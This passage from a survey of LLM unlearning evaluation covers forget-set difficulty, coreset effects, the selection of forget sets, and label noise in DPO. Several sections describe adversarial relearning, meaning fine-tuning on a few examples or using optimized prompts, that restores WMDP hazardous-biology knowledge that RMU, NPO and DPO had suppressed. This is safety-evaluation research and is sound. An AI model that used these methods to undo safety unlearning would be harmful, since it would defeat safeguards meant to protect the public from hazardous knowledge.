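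The five wrong answers can also make the score misleading. A method that makes the model favour the kind of wrong answer on GPT-4's list raises the truth ratio, even if the right answer is as probable as before. Thaker and colleagues point out that the truth ratio is undefined for the name filter described above, because the filter gives every answer containing the author's name a probability of zero and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

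## How do the quality and difficulty of the forget set change the result?

Changing the forget set produces a different unlearned model, which changing the test questions does not. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), NPO scored 54 out of 100 for forgetting when unlearning TOFU's standard forget set, and 36 when unlearning other TOFU questions chosen to be hard to unlearn. Someone who saw only one of these scores would mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the method.

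Forget sets differ in difficulty, or how hard their facts are to unlearn. (For preference pairs, difficulty usually means a small reward gap instead.) They also differ in quality. Some contain repeated or irrelevant items, and some leave out part of what the model should forget.

### Memorization and entanglement

The study of difficulty began mostly with image classifiers. In 2024, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, identified two properties of a forget set that affect how well unlearning works. One is memorization, the change in the chance of a correct output when the example is left out of training. For example i in a data set D, with training algorithm A, the score is

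$$\text{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The probabilities are taken over models f trained with different seeds. Suppose 99% of models label an ordinary photo of a truck correctly after training on it, and 97% do so without training on it. The photo's score is then 0.02. If someone has mislabelled a truck photo as a frog, perhaps 95% of models label it "frog" after training on it and 3% do so without training on it, for a score of 0.92.

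The other property is entanglement, the degree to which a model represents forget and retain examples in similar ways. Just before its last layer, a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhao and colleagues divide the spread of the embeddings within the two sets by the distance between the sets:

$$ES=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}(\phi_i-\mu_R)^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}(\phi_j-\mu_S)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left((\mu_R-\mu)^2+(\mu_S-\mu)^2\right)}$$

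Here R is the retain set, S is the forget set, φ is an embedding, and μ_R, μ_S and μ are the average embeddings of R, S and all the data. If the embeddings of the two sets overlap, their averages are close together and the score is high.

The group varied one property at a time, building forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium or high values of that property. They graded each unlearned model by how closely its accuracy matched the retain model's on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. A model whose accuracy differs by 10, 2 and 3 percentage points on these three sets scores 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.86.

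Every method did worse when entanglement was high. Most methods also did worse on highly memorized images, but relabelling methods, which train the model to give forget examples wrong labels, did better on them. Relabelling methods did very badly under high entanglement. Zhao and colleagues suspect that teaching a model a wrong label for one image also changes its label for similar images in the retain set.

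Part of the memorization result follows from the definitions. A retain model still labels a weakly memorized image correctly, so the original model already matches the retain model on that image before unlearning. If the original model labels 100% of the forget set correctly, the forget-set factor starts at 0.98 when the retain model labels 98% correctly, and at 0.10 when the retain model labels only 10% correctly. It is therefore more useful to compare an unlearned model with the original model on the same forget set.

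The definition also makes some facts easy to unlearn for one goal and hard for another. Thousands of training documents may state that Paris is the capital of France. Leaving out one of them barely changes the model, so that document has a memorization score near zero, and exact unlearning of it requires almost no change. Stopping the model from naming Paris at all is much harder. By contrast, without the training data a model could only guess facts about TOFU's invented authors, so most of those facts should have scores near 1.

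The difficulty of unlearning depends on the model as well as the forget set. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the same three unlearning algorithms on different models, using the same data. With all three algorithms, less entangled models gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that the result of unlearning also depends on the rest of the training data. They consider methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set, as gradient ascent does. For example, a simple classifier that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen would store 3 whether it was trained on 3, 5 and 9 or on 3, 8 and 9. Retraining without the 3 would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. The unlearning method receives the same model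 and the same request in both cases, so it cannot match both results. The proof shows that, for certain learners, no such method can be guaranteed to work on every data set. It does not show that gradient ascent must fail on a typical language model.

### Predicting difficulty in a language model

Measuring memorization directly means training many models with and without an example, which costs too much for a large language model. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that needs only the trained model, called memory removal difficulty (MRD). They add small random changes δ to the parameters θ and record how much the log probability of a text changes. By analogy with long-term memories that survive a minor brain injury, they expect a text to be hard to unlearn if its probability hardly moves. For a text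 of n tokens,

$$\text{MRD}=\left|\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|$$

where P_t is the log probability of token t given the tokens before it. A small MRD means a hard text. Feng and colleagues argue that common facts, simple sentences such as "The cat is sleeping", and texts with strong links to other examples are harder to unlearn than rare or complicated ones.

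The formula exaggerates small changes in probabilities near 100%. If a token's probability falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, its log probability roughly doubles, which counts as a change of about 100%, while a fall from 50% to 40% counts as only 32%. A text that the model predicts almost perfectly can therefore look easy to unlearn after a negligible change.

The procedure printed in the paper also differs from the definition. The definition averages the changes over all perturbations and then takes the absolute value, so opposite changes cancel, whereas the procedure takes the absolute value of each change before averaging. If two perturbations give +0.10 and −0.08, the definition yields 0.01 and the procedure 0.09. Feng and colleagues prove that the definition approximates the curvature of the log probability, meaning how sharply its slope changes around the current parameters. Their proof does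 not cover the procedure, whose result depends mainly on the slope when the perturbations are small.

Cheng and colleagues instead examine circuits. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's layers and attention heads that matter most for a particular answer. Their circuit-guided unlearning difficulty (CUD) takes four steps:

1. They unlearn with a loss like that of gradient difference and search for small groups of forget examples whose loss ends up high (easy) or low (hard). They repeat this with five seeds and keep the examples that appear every time.
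2. They trace the circuits of these examples in the original model, which gives one easy and one hard reference circuit.
3. For any other example, they compute the similarity of its circuit to the easy reference, s_E, and to the hard one, s_H.
4. They combine the two similarities into a score from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard):

$$\text{CUD}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

An example with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.6 scores 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The circuits of hard examples relied more on later layers than those of easy examples. One connection from layer 6 to layer 12 appeared in 31% of the hard circuits and 13% of the easy ones. The score had almost no correlation with text length (−0.02).

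Cheng and colleagues used CUD to select an easy and a hard forget set from TOFU, but did not state the cut-off or the size of either set. They ran each unlearning method with the same settings on all three sets. The forgetting score below is 100 minus ROUGE, so a higher score means more forgetting. UNDIAL trains a model on an altered version of its own output probabilities.

| Method | Easy set | Default set | Hard set |
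|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Average | 61.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

The hard set lowered the average by 14 points, and the easy set raised it by 3. The methods stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. NPO's lead over gradient difference shrank from 10.6 points on the default set to 2.5 on the hard one, while UNDIAL's lead over SimNPO grew from 2.8 to 10.0.

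It is uncertain how much of the 14-point gap comes from resistance to unlearning, because the paper gives a single score for the original model, 22.0, instead of one for each set. If the original model already reproduced the answers in the hard set more closely, part of the gap existed before unlearning. The appendix also lists a published checkpoint as the "original model" for each method, and the checkpoint's name marks it as already unlearned on TOFU's default set. If the default scores came from those checkpoints, their makers may have tuned the settings for that set, which would widen the gap.

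CUD's reference circuits come from examples that did or did not resist unlearning with gradient difference, so the result for that method is partly circular. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless describe CUD as a prediction made before unlearning and independent of its outcome. The drops for NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL are better evidence, since those methods played no part in choosing the references. Replacing the gradient difference loss with UNDIAL's gave similar CUD scores, with a correlation of 0.76. A stricter test would build the reference circuits from half of TOFU's fictional authors and predict difficulty for the other half.

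Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between CUD and MRD over TOFU, after rescaling MRD so that high values of both measures mean hard. They conclude that the two capture different information. But if both are meant to measure difficulty, the negative sign is a problem, because examples that look hard by one measure tend to look slightly easy by the other. A correlation this low also means that the two measures cannot both correlate above about 0.60 with actual resistance to unlearning.

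### Popular facts, rare facts and invented facts

A model learns some facts from a handful of documents and others from thousands. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, DUET (called DUAL in an earlier version), to test whether this difference affects unlearning. It has 28,600 questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measures a fact's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages linked to its subject and its object. The group kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B already answered roughly correctly.

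They compared the released model with a copy they fine-tuned on all the questions. Most of their experiments used questions about cities, with the least popular 5% or the most popular 5% as the forget set. The table shows accuracy according to an automated judge. The ranges cover gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, all at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

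| Model | Facts to forget | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after | Retain accuracy before | Retain accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Rare | 58% | 35–37% | 84% | 67–75% |
| Released | Popular | 92% | 79–82% | 84% | 75–82% |
| Fine-tuned | Rare | 77% | 51–57% | 86% | 83–85% |
| Fine-tuned | Popular | 86% | 25–28% | 86% | 56–68% |

In the released model, popular facts were harder to remove. The three methods removed 11–13% of the original accuracy on popular facts, compared with 37–40% on rare ones. The pattern reversed in the fine-tuned model, where they removed about 70% on popular facts and 26–34% on rare ones. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are much harder to erase, and for fine-tuned models they report this resistance at low learning rates. At the learning rate in the table, the methods removed popular facts more thoroughly but also damaged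 the retain set much more. Whether popular facts count as hard to remove therefore depends on the learning rate and on whether the measure of difficulty includes damage to the retain set.

The group also reports that unlearning improved the released model's memory of popular facts, because ROUGE-L on the forget set rose from 0.77 to about 0.92. They suggest that the model had in effect received extra training on familiar material. But in the same runs, the model's accuracy as scored by the judge fell from 92% to about 80%. A change in the model's wording would explain both results better than a stronger memory would.

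A method that does well on benchmarks that rely on fine-tuning, such as TOFU, may do worse on facts from pretraining, the model's first training. Borisiuk and colleagues found that unlearning was easier to control in fine-tuned models than in released models, and that fine-tuned models kept 10–50% more on the retain set at the same learning rate.

The experiment doesn't test that prediction directly. The DUET model already knew the facts before fine-tuning, so the experiment compares facts learned once with facts learned twice, whereas TOFU's facts are new to the model. The fine-tuning also covered the retain questions, which may have protected them. The results also depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. After NPO, ROUGE-L on the city forget set was 0.36 with LoRA but 0.997 when the researchers had fine-tuned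 all the parameters, so in the second case the model had forgotten almost nothing.

Invented facts also have fewer links to the rest of what a model knows. Singh and colleagues give this as a reason for basing their LPF questions on real but obscure events, which models know from pretraining but are less interconnected than Harry Potter. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) notes that its two data sets arrange facts differently. In its extended version of TOFU, the facts to forget are all about two authors, so each piece of training text contains only forget facts or only retain facts. The other data set has 862 facts about 100 invented people and their relations, and a single text can contain both kinds. TOFU doesn't test whether a method can remove one fact from a text while keeping another fact in the same text.

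Popularity is also an imperfect stand-in for frequency. Famous cities are mentioned more often than small towns, but they are also connected to more facts, and either difference could affect unlearning. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) describes a cleaner design, in which researchers train models from scratch on invented biographies with randomly drawn details, such as names, birthdays, universities and employers. The researchers then unlearn people who appeared often or seldom in the training data. This lets frequency vary without fame or real-world connections varying too.

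### When difficulty changes the ranking

If one method is better on easy items and another is better on hard items, their ranking changes once the forget set contains a large enough share of hard items. Suppose method A makes a model forget 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while method B makes it forget 80% and 60%. If h is the share of hard items, the model forgets 0.95 − 0.65h of the whole set under A and 0.80 − 0.20h under B, so B ranks higher once h exceeds 1/3.

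| Method | Easy items forgotten | Hard items forgotten | Total with 20% hard | Total with 60% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 82% | 56% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 76% | 68% |

Method A leads method B by 6 points on the easier forget set and trails by 12 on the harder one, so they score the same when a third of the items are hard. If B had been better on both kinds of item, it would have led in any mixture. The calculation assumes that a method unlearns a given item equally well in any mixture, which is only approximately true because unlearning each item changes the same parameters.

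In the CUD results, UNDIAL leads and gradient difference comes last on the easy, default and hard sets, so there is no such reversal. DUET does show one in the fine-tuned model. NPO forgot rare facts more thoroughly than gradient difference, with a ROUGE-L of 0.43 against 0.76, but gradient difference forgot popular facts more thoroughly, with 0.22 against NPO's 0.36. By the same arithmetic, the two methods would change places when popular facts make up about 70% of the forget set.

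But their retention ranking also reversed. Gradient difference scored 0.99 on the retain set after unlearning rare facts and 0.76 after popular ones, while NPO scored 0.94 and 0.85. In both cases, the method that forgot more also retained less. The reversal may only mean that this learning rate was too low for gradient difference on rare facts and too high on popular ones. It doesn't establish that either method offers a better trade-off.

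Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by training every unlearned model to the same forgetting threshold and then comparing what else the models could still do. They ran the experiment on five randomly drawn sets of examples to forget. NPO usually preserved more of the model's other abilities than gradient difference did, but the order reversed for some sets. The choice of examples can therefore decide which method looks better, though five draws are too few to estimate how often this happens.

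In another case, Zhao and colleagues' relabelling methods did better on highly memorized images, while most other methods did worse. Difficulty therefore sometimes lowers every method's score without changing their ranking, and sometimes favours one kind of method. Readers can tell which has happened when a comparison reports easy and hard items separately, but not from a single average over the forget set.

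### When a small part of the forget set is enough

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that even when a benchmark's forget set contains hundreds of texts, a method doesn't need most of them. A small part of the set, called a coreset, can give the same result as the whole. Before unlearning, the model in the paper's WMDP experiments answered 64.7% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

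| Part of the forget set | Accuracy after RMU | Accuracy after NPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Random 10% | 27.6% | 25.5% |
| Random 5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |

The results for random parts are averages over five draws, which varied by one or two points. MMLU accuracy stayed within about two points of the full-set result. The effect also appeared on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on MUSE. Three methods that chose the examples in more elaborate ways did no better than random selection.

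Unlearning with a smaller part of the forget set takes more passes over the data. With 1% of the forget set, RMU needed more than 70 epochs (complete passes) to match the result of its usual single epoch on the full set. Seventy passes over 1% of the data amount to about 70% of one full pass, so the total amount of training was similar. RMU needed enough training on biology text, but the text apparently didn't have to be very varied.

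Pal and colleagues found that RMU can produce most of its drop in accuracy without whole sentences. They had o1, an OpenAI model, pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity, then ran RMU on those words alone for 300 epochs. When asked to continue forget-set texts, the resulting model wrote nonsense, as did the models unlearned on full texts.

Pal and colleagues suggest that the texts in these forget sets are so closely related that unlearning a few affects the rest. RMU's sensitivity to single terms such as "SARS-CoV-2" fits this explanation. If so, a low WMDP score is evidence that a method has suppressed a subject, but much weaker evidence that it has removed specific facts. The finding shouldn't carry over to a benchmark of unrelated facts. If unlearning one fictitious author in TOFU also erased nineteen others, that would be collateral damage.

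Models that score the same right after unlearning can still differ in how much knowledge they regain during later fine-tuning. Under adversarial prompts, models unlearned with 5% of the data and with all of it recovered 21 and 22 points of accuracy, respectively. But when Pal and colleagues fine-tuned NPO-unlearned models on up to 600 unrelated examples, such as school mathematics problems, the models unlearned on small parts of the data sometimes regained more of the knowledge, and faster.

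### Finding or writing the forget set

Benchmarks supply a clean forget set, but a person who asks a company to remove something may have only a few examples of unwanted output. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reproduced this situation by hiding 100 Harry Potter texts among about 15,000 unrelated instructions and answers. In a harder version they hid 200 WMDP biology items among 20,000 medical ones. Their method, GRACE, starts from 10 or 20 known examples:

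1. It computes the gradient of the loss on the known examples, which is the direction in which training on them would move the parameters.
2. It collects the items in the mixed data whose gradients point most nearly the same way, 400 for Harry Potter and 800 for biology.
3. From these candidates it picks a small group whose combined gradients come close to that direction, which avoids choosing many near-copies.
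4. For the retain set, it removes that direction from the gradients of the remaining items and picks varied examples from what is left.

At least 300 of the 400 Harry Potter candidates must be irrelevant, since only 100 relevant texts exist. An irrelevant item in the forget set trains the model to forget something it should keep. Bushipaka and colleagues compared GRACE with RASLIK, an earlier method that can choose redundant items because it ranks each item separately by the similarity of its gradient. Across four unlearning methods and two model families, GRACE left the model more useful in most settings, with about the same forgetting. The choice of data therefore changed the result even when the unlearning method was the same.

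This is consistent with the success of random selection on WMDP. Pal and colleagues drew at random from texts that were all on the right subject, so a bad draw did little harm. A random draw from Bushipaka and colleagues' Harry Potter data would consist almost entirely of unrelated material. GRACE also selects the retain set, so its advantage may not come from better forget examples.

Another solution is to have a language model write the forget set, as Jin and colleagues do for RWKU. Such text is easy to produce, but it may be incomplete, and some of it may be false. If a model names the wrong birthplace, gradient ascent on that sentence makes the wrong answer less likely and may make the right one more likely. Pal and colleagues' keyword experiment suggests that rough, machine-selected text can be enough to suppress a whole subject, but it doesn't test the removal of individual facts. To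 test that, researchers would need to run the same method on machine-written and human-checked texts about the same people, and score both models on the same questions.

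## Can a test make unlearning look worse than it is?

Most of the errors described so far make unlearning look more thorough than it is, but tests can also make it look less thorough. Some researchers train an unlearned model a little further, or put specially optimized text in front of each question, and then check whether the forgotten answers come back. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng and colleagues argue that the test itself may have supplied the knowledge, though researchers usually take a recovery as proof that it never left the model.

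### A recovery after five examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment at the centre of this dispute in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Zephyr-7B answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Training the unlearned model on five more examples raised its accuracy to 62.4%.

Feng and colleagues report that the five examples came from the retain set, but the original table says they came from the forget set. The slip matters because forget-set text might contain some of the answers. It doesn't remove the puzzle, though, since ten retain-set examples did almost as well:

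| Accuracy on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After five forget-set examples (best result) | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Here, DPO represents ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. Łucki and colleagues chose the retain set because it overlaps very little with the forgotten material, so training on it should teach the model nothing new about hazardous biology. They conclude that all three methods mostly hide knowledge.

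### Getting better at questions about strangers

Feng and colleagues tested the assumption behind that choice on TOFU's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known any of the authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on held-out ones. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. In a relearning test, evaluators would have attributed this rise to knowledge that survived unlearning.

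The experiment works only if the held-out questions concern different authors. A random draw of 500 questions would cover roughly 94% of the authors, and a question about someone's birthplace can help a model answer one about their language. Feng and colleagues say the questions are about distinct people, which would rule out such overlap.

Such a gain could have several causes. GPT-4 gave many authors names that fit their birthplaces. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) quotes a question about an author born in Kuwait City, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and another about one born in Taipei, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. If the wrong options are names from other parts of the world, anyone can pick the right one. The wording of the options may also reveal the answer. If the right option were the longest in 60% of questions, a model that learned to pick the longest would score 60%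 without knowing anything about the authors. Or the model may have learned to answer with a letter, which small models often do badly at first. Feng and colleagues don't establish which of these happened.

None of them explains the RMU result as well as hidden knowledge does. Łucki and colleagues retrained the RMU model on running text, which contains no answer options and so can't teach tricks for choosing among them. (They used multiple-choice questions for NPO and DPO, so the objection is stronger for those methods.) The RMU model's recovered score was also very close to the original 64.4%, as one would expect if an old ability had returned. They also reached 64.7% without further training, by cancelling a shift that RMU had introduced into the model's activations. They used the original model to calculate that shift, but they still reached 52% to 55% without the original model.

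### How much could a prompt carry?

The second kind of test leaves the model unchanged and puts an optimized prompt in front of every question. One such prompt of 100 tokens raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues ask whether the prompt could have contained the answers. It takes two bits to specify one of four equally likely options, so the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take

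$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits.}$$

The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 15 bits and the whole prompt about 1,500, which is just enough to hold the answers.

The first figure is actually too high. Guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right, and an answer key that may be wrong 45% of the time can be much shorter than a perfect one. Information theory gives the minimum per question as

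$$2 - H(0.45) - 0.45\log_2 3 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits,}$$

where H(0.45), about 0.99, is the uncertainty in bits about whether a given answer is wrong. That comes to roughly 380 bits for all 1,300 questions, so the prompt had room to spare.

But the estimate shows only that injection was possible, because any 100 tokens have the same capacity, whatever their content. For the prompt to have injected the answers, the search that produced it would have needed access to them, and the model would have needed to be able to extract them from the prompt. Łucki and colleagues optimized their prompt on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search also used the original model, so more information could have entered that way.

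Feng and colleagues also tried to produce an injection. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, then used this copy and seven of the questions to find a prompt. That prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The seven questions account for at most half a percentage point of the gain. The prompt may have carried knowledge over from the copy, as Feng and colleagues suggest, or it may have helped a small model use what it already knew. Repeating the search with a copy trained on wrong answers would help to distinguish these explanations, because the resulting prompt should lower the score only if it injects knowledge.

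### Why a fair test may have to be severe

A gentle test has a drawback too, since it passes models whose knowledge one routine update could restore. Singh and colleagues, who count a fact as forgotten only if every wording of the question fails to elicit it, point out that companies often fine-tune models already in use, and that privacy law requires personal data to be unrecoverable. They took models that had unlearned their LPF questions and trained them further on either unrelated data or the LPF retain set. The table gives worst-case accuracy, which was 76% for the original model.

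| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

KL-Div resembles JensUn, the group's own method, but uses a different loss. The first four rows all come from 200 steps of unlearning.

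Injection can hardly explain the rise from 2% to 51%. The answers are specific dates, names and places, which a model can't pick out by elimination, and the unrelated data didn't contain them. If the data had taught the facts, the model unlearned with JensUn should have improved too, but it scored only 3% with the same data. Gradient difference had evidently left much of the knowledge in place, and the test supplied little of it.

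JensUn's result is harder to interpret, because the model could keep the knowledge and still reply "No idea" if that habit were strong enough to survive further training. The 200-step version reached 23% after training on the retain set, so some knowledge remained at that stage. When Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the forget questions for two of the five events, its accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps of retraining and 15% after 1,000.

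A small recovery in a relearning test can also mean that unlearning has wrecked the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B, relearning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU but very little in models whose general behavior had collapsed. JensUn's 400-step model had not collapsed, since it had a win rate of 53% against the original.

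The choice of training data can also determine which method looks more durable. RMU's effect barely changed after unrelated training on LPF, but it nearly disappeared on WMDP after training on a few biology texts. Fan and colleagues similarly find that methods like NPO are generally more durable when the new training uses part of the forget set, while methods like RMU are generally more durable when it concerns an unrelated task.

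### When the same wording brings a name back

TOFU's regular wording can help a model guess, but it can also help expose what a model still knows. Yoon and colleagues made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors and then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked about the forgotten authors but never for their names. The other asked for the full names of entirely different authors, in the same form as the test questions.

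The second set consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the forgotten authors restored no names, while a few training steps on the other authors' names restored some. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name. A model that had never been trained on text about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti might guess an Arabic name for him, but it would be unlikely to guess his full name.

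Yoon and colleagues explain the recovery by comparing the loss on different parts of the answer. Gradient ascent had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more strongly than the name that follows it. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name as well. When they unlearned with varied wordings instead, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps.

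The amount of retraining is a confounder in relearning experiments. *BLUR* (2025) retrained models on texts that did not contain the test answers and reported that texts closer to the forgotten topic restored more of the forgotten knowledge. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the sets of texts differed in size, so one pass over a larger set meant more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, "lorem ipsum" filler restored Harry Potter answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

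A model can't learn about Harry Potter from filler, but the score measured ROUGE-L overlap with the original model's answers, which can rise just because a damaged model starts writing normal sentences again. The exact names in the TOFU experiment are stronger evidence.

### The retain model as a control

The most direct way to separate surviving knowledge from injected knowledge is to put a retain model through the same procedure. Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's score from 30% to 60%. If a retain model's score rises from 30% to 58% on the same data, the retraining explains nearly all of the unlearned model's gain. If the retain model only reaches 33%, the other 27 points of that gain must come from something that unlearning left behind.

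Dorna and colleagues turned this comparison into a formula. With m for a model's score on the forget set, a for before retraining and b for after, they compute

$$r=\frac{m_{ret}^{a}-m_{ret}^{b}}{m_{unl}^{a}-m_{unl}^{b}},\qquad R=\min(r,1)$$

If the retain model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, R is 0.5. An R of 1 means the unlearned model regained the material no faster than a model learning it for the first time.

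They retrained on the forget set, which taught every model the answers, so the test is informative only because it compares how fast the unlearned models and the retain model improve. They use R to grade scores rather than unlearning methods. A score is suspect if it indicates that a model has unlearned the data but then rises sharply on retraining. On TOFU, R was 0.48 for ROUGE and 0.43 for the truth ratio, meaning that the unlearned models typically gained about twice as much as the retain model on these scores. For the probability of a paraphrased answer, R was 0.98. The apparent speed of recovery therefore depends heavily on the score used.

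The formula has a weakness when the two models start at different levels. If unlearning has reduced a model to gibberish with a ROUGE of 0.05, the retain model starts at 0.35, and both reach 0.45 after retraining, then R is 0.25. The unlearned model seems to have remembered something, but three quarters of its gain only brought it to the retain model's starting score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses the same problem in comparisons between unlearning methods by comparing versions that had almost the same forget accuracy before retraining.

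Comparing an unlearned model with a retain model can change the conclusion of a test. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators that had unlearned one class of picture. After a short retraining on 20 examples, every unlearned model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, produced less of the forgotten class than the retain model did. Without the retain model, any return of that class would have looked like failed unlearning. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, every unlearned model produced more of the forgotten class than the retain model. Each figure comes from a single run and 128 generated images, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

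Łucki and colleagues had no retain model to compare with Zephyr-7B, because making one would have meant repeating Zephyr-7B's pretraining without the hazardous texts. The rise in accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4% therefore lacks its most direct control. Researchers could approximate that control by adding questions in the same format about facts the model can't have seen, such as invented ones. If accuracy on those questions also rose, the procedure would be teaching test-taking or supplying clues.

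### Two principles for a fair test

Feng and colleagues draw two principles from their experiments. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should not add information to the unlearned model. Read strictly, this would rule out retraining on the forget set, retraining on retain data that share regularities with it, and long prompts optimized on the test questions. It would also rule out Dorna and colleagues' experiment, even though giving the retain model the same information cancels most of the problem there. It would allow Singh and colleagues' retraining on unrelated data. In practice, Feng and colleagues accept some added information and recommend a fixed, published limit on it, though they admit that their ways of measuring it are rough.

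The second principle, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, which would rule out a general verdict based on one answer format. The optimized prompt raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9% when the program compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but accuracy with the same prompt was 26.3% when the model had to write its answer. Similarly, retraining restored the choice of letters much better than the probabilities of the answer texts, especially for NPO. Retraining also tended to need fewer examples when they had the same format as the unlearning data, so an evaluator who doesn't know that format may underestimate what a model has kept.

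Whether a recovery counts as a failure depends on who will have access to the model. Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, so it is a real danger if training on a few harmless examples brings the information back. A recovery that requires the forget set is less worrying, because whoever has the forget set already has the information.

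## How does the quality of preference data change alignment results?

DPO runs on the same model with the same settings can produce different scores if they use different preference pairs. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters separately on five public datasets. Its average score over 14 benchmarks was 50.1 before this training and between 50.2 and 54.0 after it, depending on the dataset.

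The "quality" of preference data can mean correct labels, good chosen answers, informative rejected answers, or clear prompts. Each of these affects the DPO loss differently.

### Where quality enters the loss

The DPO loss on one preference pair is −log σ(t), where t is β times the log ratio of the chosen answer minus β times that of the rejected one. This t is an implicit reward gap, because it comes from the language model's own probabilities, while the ordinary reward gap comes from a separate reward model. The gradient of the loss is

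$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-t)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each training step pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The weight σ(−t) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the two answers grows.

The label determines which answer counts as y_w, so a wrong label reverses the step. The model learns to write the chosen answer. The rejected answer matters through how it differs from the chosen one, since whatever the two share largely cancels in the brackets. The prompt determines whether one answer can be clearly better. If a prompt is so vague that annotators would split evenly, the label is close to random.

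### How wrong labels limit the gap

Suppose that answer A is better than answer B, but a share e of the labels for such pairs says the opposite. If t is the implicit gap in favour of A, the expected loss is

$$L(t)=-(1-e)\log\sigma(t)-e\log\sigma(-t)$$

Its derivative is σ(t) − (1 − e), which is zero when σ(t) = 1 − e. Solving for t gives the gap with the smallest loss:

$$t^*=\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

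With no wrong labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With 20% wrong labels, the loss is smallest when the gap is log 4, or about 1.39. Widening the gap further adds more loss from the wrongly labelled pairs than it removes from the correctly labelled ones. The loss is smallest at a gap of 2.20 with 10% wrong labels, 0.85 with 30%, and zero with 50%.

This limit still allows large changes in probability. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1.39 means a log-ratio difference of 13.9, so A can become about a million times more probable relative to B than it was in the reference model. Random errors don't change the order of answers, but they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, a true gap of 3 shrinks to 1.22 and a true gap of 1 to 0.57.

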